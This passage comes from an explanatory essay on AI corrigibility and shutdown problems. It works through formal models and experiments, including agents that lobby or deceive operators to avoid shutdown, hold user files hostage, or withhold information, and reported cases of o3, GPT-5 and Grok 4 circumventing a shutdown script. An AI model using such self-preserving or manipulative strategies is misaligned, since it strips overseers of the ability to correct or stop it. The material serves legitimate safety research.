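| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers consider correct | Depends on which Bob they choose | Somebody has to make that choice, and it can still harm Derek |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Do nothing | May allow only inaction |

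Existing systems resemble several of these. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow real-time reward, because people click on what they want at that moment. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer that wins the reader over therefore gets a higher rating for doing so. Under final reward, even a single step is enough to make influencing Bob worthwhile, because Bob, once converted, scores the conversion at +100.

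Making a system short-sighted prevents slow manipulation but not manipulation that gets quick results. A short-sighted news service will offer sensational headlines that people click on today, even if they trust it less tomorrow. A service that planned further ahead would take the lost trust into account.

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, is the researchers' own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every cognitive state the person could reach. The system then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy can beat under one of these states without scoring lower under another. Showing Bob conspiracy theories doesn't qualify, because under his original preferences it scores −500 over five steps, while doing nothing scores 50.

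In effect, each version of the person has a veto, and the system does nothing if any of them uses it. This protects the original Bob from his conversion, but it also empowers versions of him that nobody would want to consult. Suppose the system could show him a short film about checking news stories, which the original Bob would enjoy and the altered Bob would hate even more than being left alone. The altered Bob's objection rules out the film, even though he may never exist unless the system creates him.

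Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are deliberately simple, and they grant that readers may disagree with their verdicts on particular cases. But even an unrealistic example of failure is enough to show that an objective cannot be trusted everywhere. In an experiment that Carroll also worked on, chatbots learned to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible simulated clients, which suggests that training can produce this kind of influence in practice.

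### The same numbers for a personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula of this kind will work. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised, she scores the nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she now wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired.

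The trainer's case has the same scores and transitions as Bob's. Many people would approve of the trainer but condemn the system that converts Bob. If both reactions are right, no objective that uses only the scores and transitions can give the right result in both cases, because its inputs are the same in each.

One reply is that the model leaves out how the change comes about. Diana's trainer gets her to exercise, while Bob's system feeds him falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever include everything morally relevant about every influence a general-purpose system might have. Still, to treat Bob and Diana differently, a designer has to judge how each is changed, as Chwang had to do for brainwashing. The tired Diana may also be right to object. If she has said that she wants to be left alone, a trainer that overrides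 her for the sake of the woman she will be in an hour is being paternalistic.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A later paper, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), agrees with them that the right objective is undetermined until someone specifies which changing preferences should count. It concludes from the ParetoUD result that "robustness alone collapses alignment into triviality", and calls for a way to evaluate the changes themselves. It also criticises the model for treating a person's values as a single layer.

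ParetoUD is trivial in Bob's case, where it allows only inaction, but not in every case. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD permits the system to frighten him for his own good in this way, because all his possible selves score it at least as high as doing nothing. The researchers find it hard to say whether the result is acceptable.

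Objectives that compare a policy with inaction also require a definition of inaction. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had always done nothing, and they admit that this can be hard to specify in practice. For the Dutch patient, inaction could mean leaving the stimulator as it was, which left him manic, or removing its influence, which left him bedridden and clear-headed. His doctors had to choose one of these states before they could ask him anything.

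## Removing the motive to influence a refusal

AI designers decide what they train or program a system to pursue, which gives them more control than a patient has over what her surgeon cares about or voters have over what their superintendent wants. If designers could build a system that gained nothing from a change in a person's answer, it would have no reason to influence any of that person's judgements, so they would not need to settle which judgement counts. This repair denies premise 4, the claim that the powerful party has reason to change the conditions of refusal.

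Soares and colleagues would rather remove the motive than block the methods it leads to. They write that if a toaster design is going to burn the bread, nobody should fix it by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil. They want a system that never searches for ways to mislead its programmers, because one that does will harm the programmers whenever the search succeeds.

### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

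Soares and colleagues study corrigibility mathematically by considering an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a utility function that scores outcomes, and it maximises the expected value of that function. Soares and colleagues list five conditions on the function.

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
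3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it has the agent pursue its ordinary task.

Talking the operators out of pressing the button falls under the second condition, and provoking them into pressing it falls under the third.

Suppose an AI agent runs a factory. Staying on is worth 10 to it, being shut down is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance that its operators will press the shutdown button. Lobbying them would cut that chance to 10% but would also subtract 1 from the agent's payoff, whatever they decide. Without lobbying, it expects 0.5 × 10 = 5. With lobbying, it expects 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so it lobbies.

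The designers could offer the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. If the reward is below 7.5, the agent still gains by lobbying. If the agent can also spend 1 to provoke the operators and raise the chance of shutdown to 90%, it gains by doing so when the reward is above 12.5. A reward of 10 removes both motives, but the range of rewards that works narrows as the cost of influence falls. If lobbying and provocation cost 0.1 each, the reward has to be between 9.75 and 10.25.

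The shutdown reward needed to remove the motive to lobby changes with the agent's prospects. If a large order raises the value of running to 20, an agent with a shutdown reward of 10 expects 18 if it lobbies its operators and 15 if it doesn't. Soares and colleagues make the same point about an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery.

### Paying an agent for being shut down

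Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapt from Stuart Armstrong, has the agent recalculate the reward itself. Write U_N for the score on the ordinary task, U_S for a score that rewards shutting down properly, and a for whatever the agent does before the operators decide. The agent's utility is

U_N if nobody presses the button, and

U_S + f(a) if somebody does.

The compensation term f(a) is

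f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E is the expected value given the operators' decision and the agent's earlier action. The first term of f(a) adds what the agent would expect from running, and the second subtracts what it expects from the shutdown itself. The agent therefore expects the same amount whether or not somebody presses the button, so the chance of a press no longer matters to it.

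In the factory, the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10 if the agent leaves its operators alone. If it lobbies, running is worth 9 and shutdown −1, so the compensation is again 10 and the agent ends up with 9 whether or not it is shut down. The last row of the table shows a variant in which lobbying also raises the factory's output by 2.

| | No lobbying | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown | 50% | 10% |
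| Expected value without compensation | 5 | 8 |
| Expected value with compensation | 10 | 9 |
| The same, if lobbying also raises output by 2 | 10 | 11 |

Soares and colleagues prove that a compensated agent will not give up any task performance to change the chance that somebody presses the button. It still shuts down if somebody does, because its earlier action fixed the compensation and only U_S can affect what it does next.

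An agent that gains nothing by preventing its operators from pressing the button also gains nothing by keeping the button working, which breaks the fourth condition. For example, if it writes the software for heavy machinery, it will not accept even a tiny delay to make the machines stop on command.

The formula can even create a new motive for influence, because the agent's compensation depends on what it expects given that nobody presses the button. Suppose a coin toss decides whether running is worth 10 or 0. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. But it can build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the compensation for a press is 10, and the agent expects 10 however the coin lands.

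An agent that cannot reach its shutdown button could still get its operators to press it, by committing itself to do damage after bad news. If it expects them to shut it down after news it considers good, it has reason to change their minds.

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this. Under this approach, known as causal indifference, the compensation would be what the agent would have received if nobody had pressed the button and everything else, including the coin, had stayed the same. After tails the compensation is 0, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm.

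Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, also bases the compensation on the actual state of the world when somebody presses the button. He tested his version in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 time steps. At first the agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People eventually decide that the factory should stop making petrol cars, and they press a button. After that, the agent loses 2 for each petrol car it builds. In each step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button later. If it does not lobby, they press it after the sixth step.

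Without compensation, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. When one act of lobbying delayed the press by at least a step and a half, people never pressed the button during the factory's life. With compensation, the agent never lobbied, even when one act would have delayed the press by five steps. The simulation models people as little more than a countdown, so it tests the agent's motive to lobby, not how lobbying would affect real people.

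### Influence as a by-product

Compensation removes the agent's motive to avoid shutdown, but not its other reasons for influencing the operators. Suppose the factory's lobbying campaign also works as advertising, which raises output by 2. The compensated agent now expects 12 − 1 = 11 with the campaign and 10 without it, so it runs the campaign. The chance that its operators stop it falls from 50% to 10%, as it did when the agent was trying to avoid shutdown. The agent would also have run the campaign if doing so made shutdown more likely, but that indifference does not help operators whom the campaign has made less likely to object.

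Holtman's agent has the same gap when it can tamper with the button directly. It leaves the button alone if pressing or disabling it lowers one step's production by 1%, but tampers if doing so raises production by 1%. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, an agent with a simple form of compensation avoids its button for a gain of 0.01, while the person it is supposed to help loses 50. The gain might come from finding another use for the button's parts.

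Holtman recommends making tampering difficult. An operations centre could regularly send the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and the agent's software would stop it if no message arrived. The operators' veto then works more like a consent requirement, because a lost message halts the agent instead of leaving it running. The agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key to forge the permission.

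It is harder to penalize conversation, since many AI systems are useful because they talk to people. Developers also train some of these systems on those people's approval. A chatbot that earns a thumbs-up by winning a user over may also make that user less inclined to complain about it. Compensating the chatbot for shutdown would not remove its motive to win the user over, because that is how it scores well on its task. Premise 4 therefore still holds, since the motive for the influence need not concern the refusal.

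### Refusal as evidence

An indifferent agent neither gains nor loses by what its operators decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead give the agent a reason to care about its operators' judgement. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is, so it learns something about what she wants when she refuses.

In the game, the agent has one possible action. It can take the action immediately without asking the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the agent off. The agent and the person receive the same payoff. If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the action goes ahead only when it is good for her. If the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

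Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once gives the agent an expected payoff of 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits for a person who makes the wrong decision with probability p, it expects

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p.

This is more than 2 if p is below 0.4. More generally, when gains and losses are the same size, an agent that thinks the action is probably good should wait only if the person is less likely than the agent to be wrong. The table shows what happens as the agent becomes more confident.

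| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for someone who errs 10% of the time | Most that a perfect judge could add to acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.1 |

The agent in this model can bypass the person but cannot persuade her. If it could, then on the same numbers and at 60% confidence, it would gain 0.1 for each percentage point cut from her error rate, so it would have reason to explain its plan clearly and correct her mistakes. It would lose 3 by talking her into always saying yes, because the result would be the same as acting at once. An agent in this position therefore has a reason not to manipulate her that an indifferent agent lacks.

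At 99% confidence, the agent would gain 0.9 by talking her into always saying yes. If it could not bypass her, it would have a motive to manipulate her, and it would expect the manipulation to be good for her. A surgeon convinced that a patient will die without an operation has the same motive. If she is going to decide for herself, the agent still gains from making her more accurate, but it would do better if she always said yes than if she erred 10% of the time.

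Sometimes an agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. To behave well, the agent therefore has to judge whether the person refusing is competent, and it may judge wrongly.

Designers could try to keep the agent uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes worse choices about what to propose, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. If there were another source, the agent might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

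More basically, the agent may misunderstand what a refusal is evidence of. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent whose designers tell it to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction and leave it uncertain about what satisfies people. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives a numerical example of a similar failure. A programming error reverses a sign in the agent's model of what the person values. The agent believes that a plan is worth either 2 or 54 to her, when it is really worth either 2 or −50. Its alternatives are a safe option worth 1 and shutdown worth 0. Her refusal can inform the agent only about questions that its designers left open. Here the only open question is whether the plan is worth 2 or 54, and the plan looks best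 either way, so no order from her can change the agent's decision.

### When the refuser cannot see what the agent sees

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, gives the agent and the person different information. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has written some code, and only the agent knows which version it suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs.

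| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the user refuses when she has version 1.0, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and agrees when she has version 2.0. Their average payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. The agent then bypasses her half the time, even though it shares her goals exactly and she makes no mistakes.

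The bypass depends on the agent being unable to tell her much. If it could tell her which kind of code it had written, she would refuse both harmful combinations and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

Partial improvements are less dependable. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to about 1.33. But the agent, which previously asked about both kinds of code, now runs one kind without asking. Increasing the number of messages the agent can send may also make it ask less often.

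These results assume that the user works out what the agent's question reveals. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who ignores this and relies only on her own observations. Giving her more information can lower the payoff she shares with the agent, so even an agent that is uncertain about her wishes and has no selfish goals may have reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues add that the shared payoff may not capture everything she cares about. For example, she might want to know what the agent is doing even when knowing makes her decisions slightly worse.

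### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks which agents would interfere with a shutdown button. He proves three theorems, and each depends on assumptions that a useful agent would normally satisfy.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers better odds of a better outcome, and does not mind the act of interfering with the button, it will reliably try to bring about whichever outcome it prefers, whether that is the button being pressed or not.

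According to the Second Theorem, an agent with many preferences about how well its task goes will usually also have preferences about shutdown. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is exactly indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one. It must then prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one, because any improvement breaks an exact tie. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

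Agents need patience to be useful, but by the Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to interfere with the shutdown button. In Thornley's example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up 50 facts today to avoid being shut down before tomorrow's work.

An obvious response is to train the agent to dislike interfering. Thornley doubts that this could give people much assurance. Training might penalise an agent for physically blocking the button, but it could still make threats, use misleading arguments, build a decoy button or ask another agent to help. Developers could penalise each of these too, without knowing whether the agent had learned to avoid manipulation in general or only the methods they had thought of. Even a general aversion might give way when the agent found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its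 goals. (People also disagree about which influence counts as manipulation.)

Thornley is exploring another approach, which is to train agents with incomplete preferences. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm adds £100 to the salary. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made her prefer law. Similarly, an agent could prefer more facts to fewer when runs are the same length, but have no preference between a short run and a long one. Adding facts to the long run would not change that. The Second Theorem would not apply to such an agent, because the theorem assumes that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

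Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds. The agents could move between squares, collect coins and press a button that extended the game. The researchers rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for reaching each possible game length equally often. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

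Thorstad objects that agents with no preference about how long they operate are worse at their job. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent extends it to five. An ordinary agent extends the game if it can collect more coins by doing so. An agent without preferences about length extends it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and Thorstad questions whether shutdown resistance is common enough to justify accepting it.

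The design also does not remove all influence. The grid-world agents do not systematically prolong their games, but they still extend half of them. Incomplete preferences also would not rule out the factory's advertising campaign. If the campaign raised output by more than it cost no matter how long the agent operated, the agent would have a reason to run it unrelated to its own lifespan.

Thorstad also questions how much the First Theorem shows. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An AI agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request would give it evidence that continuing could be disastrous.

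This reply does not cover influence that comes before any request. An agent that prefers to keep running until someone objects may still have reason to write a reassuring report that keeps people from objecting. Thorstad's model leaves this possibility out because its agent interferes only after people have decided whether to make a request.

The available experiments do not settle the matter either. Thorstad discusses one by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown script and continued between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated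 the resistance in three leading models. These results are evidence that some models will resist shutdown to finish a task, but not that they will try to change a person's mind, because there was nobody for them to persuade.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does not rely on indifference or uncertainty. He gives the agent five values in a strict order:

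1. waiting for the person's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. making only true statements
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task well

Each value has a numerical weight, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh failing to defer or lying.

Nayebi proves that, in a single round of the partially observable game, every optimal policy waits for the person, preserves the off switch and says nothing false. Unlike the agent in the original off-switch game, this one keeps deferring even when it is certain or the person makes mistakes, so it would wait for the toddler's permission as readily as for an engineer's. Nayebi extends the result to repeated rounds and to agents that create other agents. He also shows that if training reproduces the values only approximately, the chance of a violation in a single round is at most proportional to the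 size of the errors.

The theorem's protection against manipulation depends on its definition of truthfulness. The agent scores +1 if every statement it makes is true and −1 if any is false. The prosecutor who chooses a convenient test and reports its result in full would score +1, and so would an agent that said nothing. If the agent thinks approval would help the task, its fifth value gives it reason to choose the true statements most likely to win approval.

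The fourth value does not necessarily close this gap. One measure Nayebi suggests for it is the highest chance of shutdown that any behaviour by the people around the agent could produce. If the agent talks a person out of pressing a working button, she could still have pressed it, so this measure stays the same.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can meet the corrigibility conditions and still leave people worse off on average, because obeying a bad decision produces a bad result. To rule this out, he assumes that switching the agent off at the start does no harm on average, and that the refuser is vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever the information available to her shows that continuing is worse. He then uses Carey and Everitt's result that an obedient agent does not make such a refuser worse off on average.

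A rational judge has much the same guarantee against the honest prosecutor. It does not cover a judge who is too exhausted to assess the evidence or who misreads it, because she is not vigilant in this sense.

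## Requiring that the refuser can still judge

Nayebi's proof that an obedient agent leaves people no worse off assumes that the refuser is vigilant. Under the definition given by Carey and Everitt, who introduced the idea of vigilance, people control an agent only if it keeps its supervisor vigilant. An agent that confuses its supervisor until she stops noticing problems fails this requirement, even if it obeys every order she gives. Premise 3 is then false for that kind of influence, because the requirement covers it.

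### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Half of its users enjoy talking to it. Continuing is worth 1 to them and −1 to the other users, and shutting down is worth 0 to everyone. The chatbot first shapes the conversation. The user then says whether she wants to stop, and the chatbot either shuts down or carries on.

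H is her request, where H = 0 means "shut down". S is what the chatbot does, where S = 0 means that it shuts down. U is how good the outcome is for her, and i is the information she has when she makes her request. U_off is how good the outcome would have been if the chatbot had shut down at that point, given everything it had already done. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

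1. Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If she asks the agent to shut down, it always does.
2. Vigilance: if E[U | i] < E[U_off | i], then H = 0. If her information shows that she would do better with the agent off, she asks it to shut down. The agent has to behave in such a way that this holds with probability 1.
3. Caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down does not, on average, leave her below a neutral level, such as her situation without the agent.

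The notation do(H = 0) means that the request to stop arrives regardless of how the conversation has gone. Without this condition, a chatbot that made sure nobody asked it to stop would count as obedient, because it would never have disobeyed a request.

A vigilant user may still shut the chatbot down unnecessarily. If she knows nothing about it and always switches it off, she is vigilant, though she gets no use out of it. If she knows more about what the chatbot will do, she can switch it off less often and remain vigilant. Medicine has a similar asymmetry, since an uninformed refusal still binds the doctor but an uninformed agreement may not count. Requiring an agent to keep its user vigilant therefore does not entitle it to dismiss her refusal as mistaken.

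Caution is necessary because an agent can make shutdown worse for the user than letting it continue. Suppose the chatbot moves the user's only copies of her files into its own storage, which it wipes when it shuts down, and starts charging a fee. Losing the files is worth −3 to her, and paying the fee if the chatbot keeps running is worth −1. Continuing is now worth 0 to a user who enjoys the conversation and −2 to one who doesn't, while shutdown is worth −3 to both. Neither has reason to ask it to stop. Both users are vigilant and the chatbot would obey a request to stop, but their average outcome is still −1. The chatbot fails only the caution condition, because E[U_off] is −3.

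An agent can also become indispensable by being useful. Carey and Everitt mention a system running an electricity network, where just switching it off could be dangerous. They think shutdown should ideally include handing control back to people responsibly, but note that researchers have given little attention to defining it.

### Two chatbots with the same results

In Carey and Everitt's model, a user asks for what she wants if the chatbot leaves her alone, and for the opposite if it manipulates her. They compare a chatbot that leaves her alone and obeys her with one that manipulates her and then does the opposite of what she asks. The table adds a third, which manipulates her and then obeys her.

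| Chatbot | User who dislikes talking | User who enjoys talking | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects and obeys | Asks it to stop, and it stops: 0 | Asks it to continue, and it continues: 1 | 1/2 |
| Manipulates and inverts | Asks it to continue, but it stops: 0 | Asks it to stop, but it continues: 1 | 1/2 |
| Manipulates and obeys | Asks it to continue, and it continues: −1 | Asks it to stop, and it stops: 0 | −1/2 |

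The first two chatbots produce the same outcomes, but only the first is shutdown instructable. The second fails the obedience condition because it carries on when a user tells it to stop. It meets the vigilance condition, even though it has reversed everything its users say, because vigilance depends on what the agent will do. When the user who dislikes talking wrongly asks it to continue, it stops anyway. Her mistake does her no harm, so by the definition she had no need to ask for shutdown. The third chatbot fails the vigilance condition because its users are harmed by their mistakes.

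The second chatbot has a property that Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. A shutdown-aligned agent always shuts down when the person's information shows that shutting down would be better for her, whether or not she asks. In symbols, if E[U | i] < E[U_off | i], then P(S = 0 | i) = 1. This property is attractive in practice because the agent could rely on what it has learned about people's preferences, whereas shutdown instructability requires somebody to supervise the agent constantly.

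But the second chatbot gets good results only because it predicts exactly how its manipulation changes what people say. If a user were immune to the manipulation and asked for what she wanted, the chatbot would still do the opposite of what she asked, and the average value would be −1/2. The chatbot that respects and obeys would still achieve 1/2. Carey and Everitt give a similar example with three possible preferences. An agent that misjudges the effect of its manipulation gets −2/3, while one that leaves the person alone and does as she says gets 2/3.

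They also prove that an agent cannot be shutdown aligned in this indirect way if it is uncertain enough about what the person wants. Such an agent has to keep her vigilant and follow her requests if it is cautious, can shut down when it chooses and does not simply shut down every time. The result does not apply to the second chatbot because it can work out her preferences perfectly from the reversed request.

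### Why the refuser does not lose on average

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent has non-negative expected value for the person who supervises it. The argument combines the three conditions.

1. Suppose that, for some information i she might have, E[U | i] < E[U_off | i].
2. By vigilance, she then asks the agent to shut down, and by obedience, it does.
3. She therefore gets exactly what shutdown would have given her, so E[U | i] = E[U_off | i]. This contradicts step 1.
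4. So E[U | i] ≥ E[U_off | i] for any information she might have.
5. Averaging over all the information she might have gives E[U] ≥ E[U_off]. (Shutting the agent down afterwards cannot change what she knew when she decided.)
6. By caution, E[U_off] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

The first five steps follow the same reasoning that guaranteed the judge 70 correct verdicts against the honest prosecutor. Caution adds a limit, which that guarantee lacked, on how far the powerful party can worsen the fallback. If the neutral level were the bridge's original condition, a highway department that let the old bridge decay to win votes for a new one would exceed that limit. But like the judge's guarantee, the proof does not guarantee the refuser any of the gains.

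The guarantee also requires her to be vigilant every time. Suppose that users who dislike the respectful chatbot forget to ask it to stop in one case in a hundred. If a user loses 1 from each lapse, the average value falls only from 0.5 to 0.495. If she loses 1,000, it falls to −4.5. Carey and Everitt prove that, however rare the lapses, the loss can be arbitrarily large if enough is at stake. Someone who knows the stakes are small can tolerate a few lapses, but we cannot assume small stakes when writing a rule for powerful systems in general.

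### Influence that the definition permits

The definition rules out some of the most worrying ways an agent could avoid shutdown. If the agent lies to a user and she therefore lets it continue when stopping it would be better, it has failed to keep her vigilant. If it threatens to wipe her files if she switches it off, and would carry out the threat, it is not cautious.

Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information either. This is true only in a limited sense, because they measure vigilance by the information the person has. Suppose 60% of an agent's plans are worth 10 to her and the rest are worth −10, and the agent knows which are which but doesn't tell her. On her information, a plan is worth 2 on average, so vigilance does not require her to stop any of them. The agent can go ahead every time and still be shutdown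 instructable. If it told her what it knew, she would stop the bad plans and the average would rise to 6, so its silence prevents those shutdowns. Shutdown instructability ensures only that she does no worse on average than if the agent were off.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge two further gaps. One is that the definition lets an agent manipulate a person on matters other than shutdown, including her mood, her preferences and her other instructions, provided it does enough good at the same time. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, since stopping it would mean losing the cure. Many people would accept that bargain if someone offered it openly, but the definition does not require anyone to offer it.

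The other gap is that an agent may manipulate a person into being vigilant. For example, a chatbot could invent stories about dangerous malfunctions so that its user checks on it every hour. Carroll and colleagues' assistant did something similar when it frightened a man into drinking enough water. Thorstad drops the usual requirement that an agent not try to cause shutdown requests, because an agent may be right to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That is sensible for an honest warning, but invented stories may produce the same request. To tell the two apart, a designer needs a test of which means are acceptable, and people dispute whether such a test exists.

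Applying the definition also requires already knowing which of a person's preferences count. An AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and once he has changed, he never asks it to stop because he loves the material. He is vigilant if U represents his new preferences but not if it represents his old ones, so someone has to choose between them before anyone can tell whether the system has kept him vigilant.

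### Who knows when she should object

Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference does not guarantee vigilance without further assumptions, so they propose treating the three conditions as constraints. The agent picks the policy that scores best on its ordinary task among those that meet all three. If any policy meets them, the method will find a shutdown-instructable one.

The method requires the agent to know when the person ought to ask for shutdown, which depends on what is good for her. Carey and Everitt concede that the definitions of vigilance and caution both contain her true utility function, U. A designer who knew U could build an agent that maximised it, and her instructions would be much less useful. A more serious problem is that corrigibility is meant to protect people when designers have got this function wrong.

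Requiring that a patient refuse whenever refusing would be better creates a serious problem for a refusal-dependent constraint. To know whether it had complied, a hospital asking her about chemotherapy would have to settle whether chemotherapy was good for her. One attraction of the constraint was that the hospital could ask her without settling that first.

The problem is smaller where people agree on which outcomes are bad. An engineer who supervises a coding agent should stop it if it is about to delete the company's database, and we can say so without a complete theory of her values. Carey and Everitt list several methods that could bring agents closer to meeting the conditions without full knowledge of U. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the person, or developers could train the agent to explain its plan's consequences and could inspect its internal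 workings for signs of lying. For caution, developers could reward agents for keeping their effects small or reversible. None of these methods has been proven to ensure vigilance every time.

Shutdown instructability is also a joint property of an agent and a particular person, so an agent cannot have it on its own. A company that tests its system with alert engineers learns little about how the system would fare with a tired operator on a night shift. But the definition concerns the agent's behavior and its consequences, not its intentions. Carey and Everitt regard this as an advantage, because a tester does not have to look inside the agent.

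### If she wanted something else

An agent may serve a person's current goals but leave her unable to achieve different ones. The AI researcher Alexander Turner proposed a test for this called non-obstruction, and suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. In Carey and Everitt's version, the tester lists other goals the person might have had and how she would have behaved with each. The agent is non-obstructive if, for every goal on the list, her expected utility is at least as high as it would be with the agent off (E[U] ≥ E[U_off]). Carey and Everitt consider only changes of goal that leave her vigilant, since a new goal might also make her pay less attention.

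Suppose a user of the chatbot cares only about getting what she asks for, so she values obedience at 1 and disobedience at −1. She makes the same requests as before. The respectful chatbot gives her 1, and the one that manipulates and inverts gives her −1. Shutting down every time would give her 0 on average, because she asks for a shutdown half the time. The chatbot that manipulates and inverts therefore obstructs her, although it served her perfectly when she cared about the conversation itself. The next table compares the tests and includes the chatbot that holds its users' files.

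| Chatbot | Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned | Non-obstructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects and obeys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulates and inverts | No | Yes | No |
| Manipulates and obeys | No | No | No |
| Obeys, but holds the user's files | No | Yes | Yes |

Non-obstruction and instructability disagree only about the last chatbot. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Their version of the test does not require caution, so it permits an agent to make itself indispensable. Turner originally compared having the AI on with never turning it on. By that standard the last chatbot does obstruct its users, who end up at −1 with it and 0 without it.

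Non-obstruction resembles ParetoUD, the objective that gave every possible version of Bob a veto and left the system with nothing to do. But under non-obstruction, a person with other goals would give other instructions, so an agent can pass Turner's test by following her instructions. Bob's system, by contrast, had to choose actions that suited every version of him without asking any of them. The tester still has to predict how the person would behave with goals she does not have.

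### Testing obedience in language models

Obedience is easier to test than vigilance, because the tester can send the shutdown request herself. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into 150 recorded sessions of AI agents working on software and command-line tasks. This is close to do(H = 0), since the request arrives whether or not anyone would have made it. They tested seven language models with six kinds of request at ten points in each session, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

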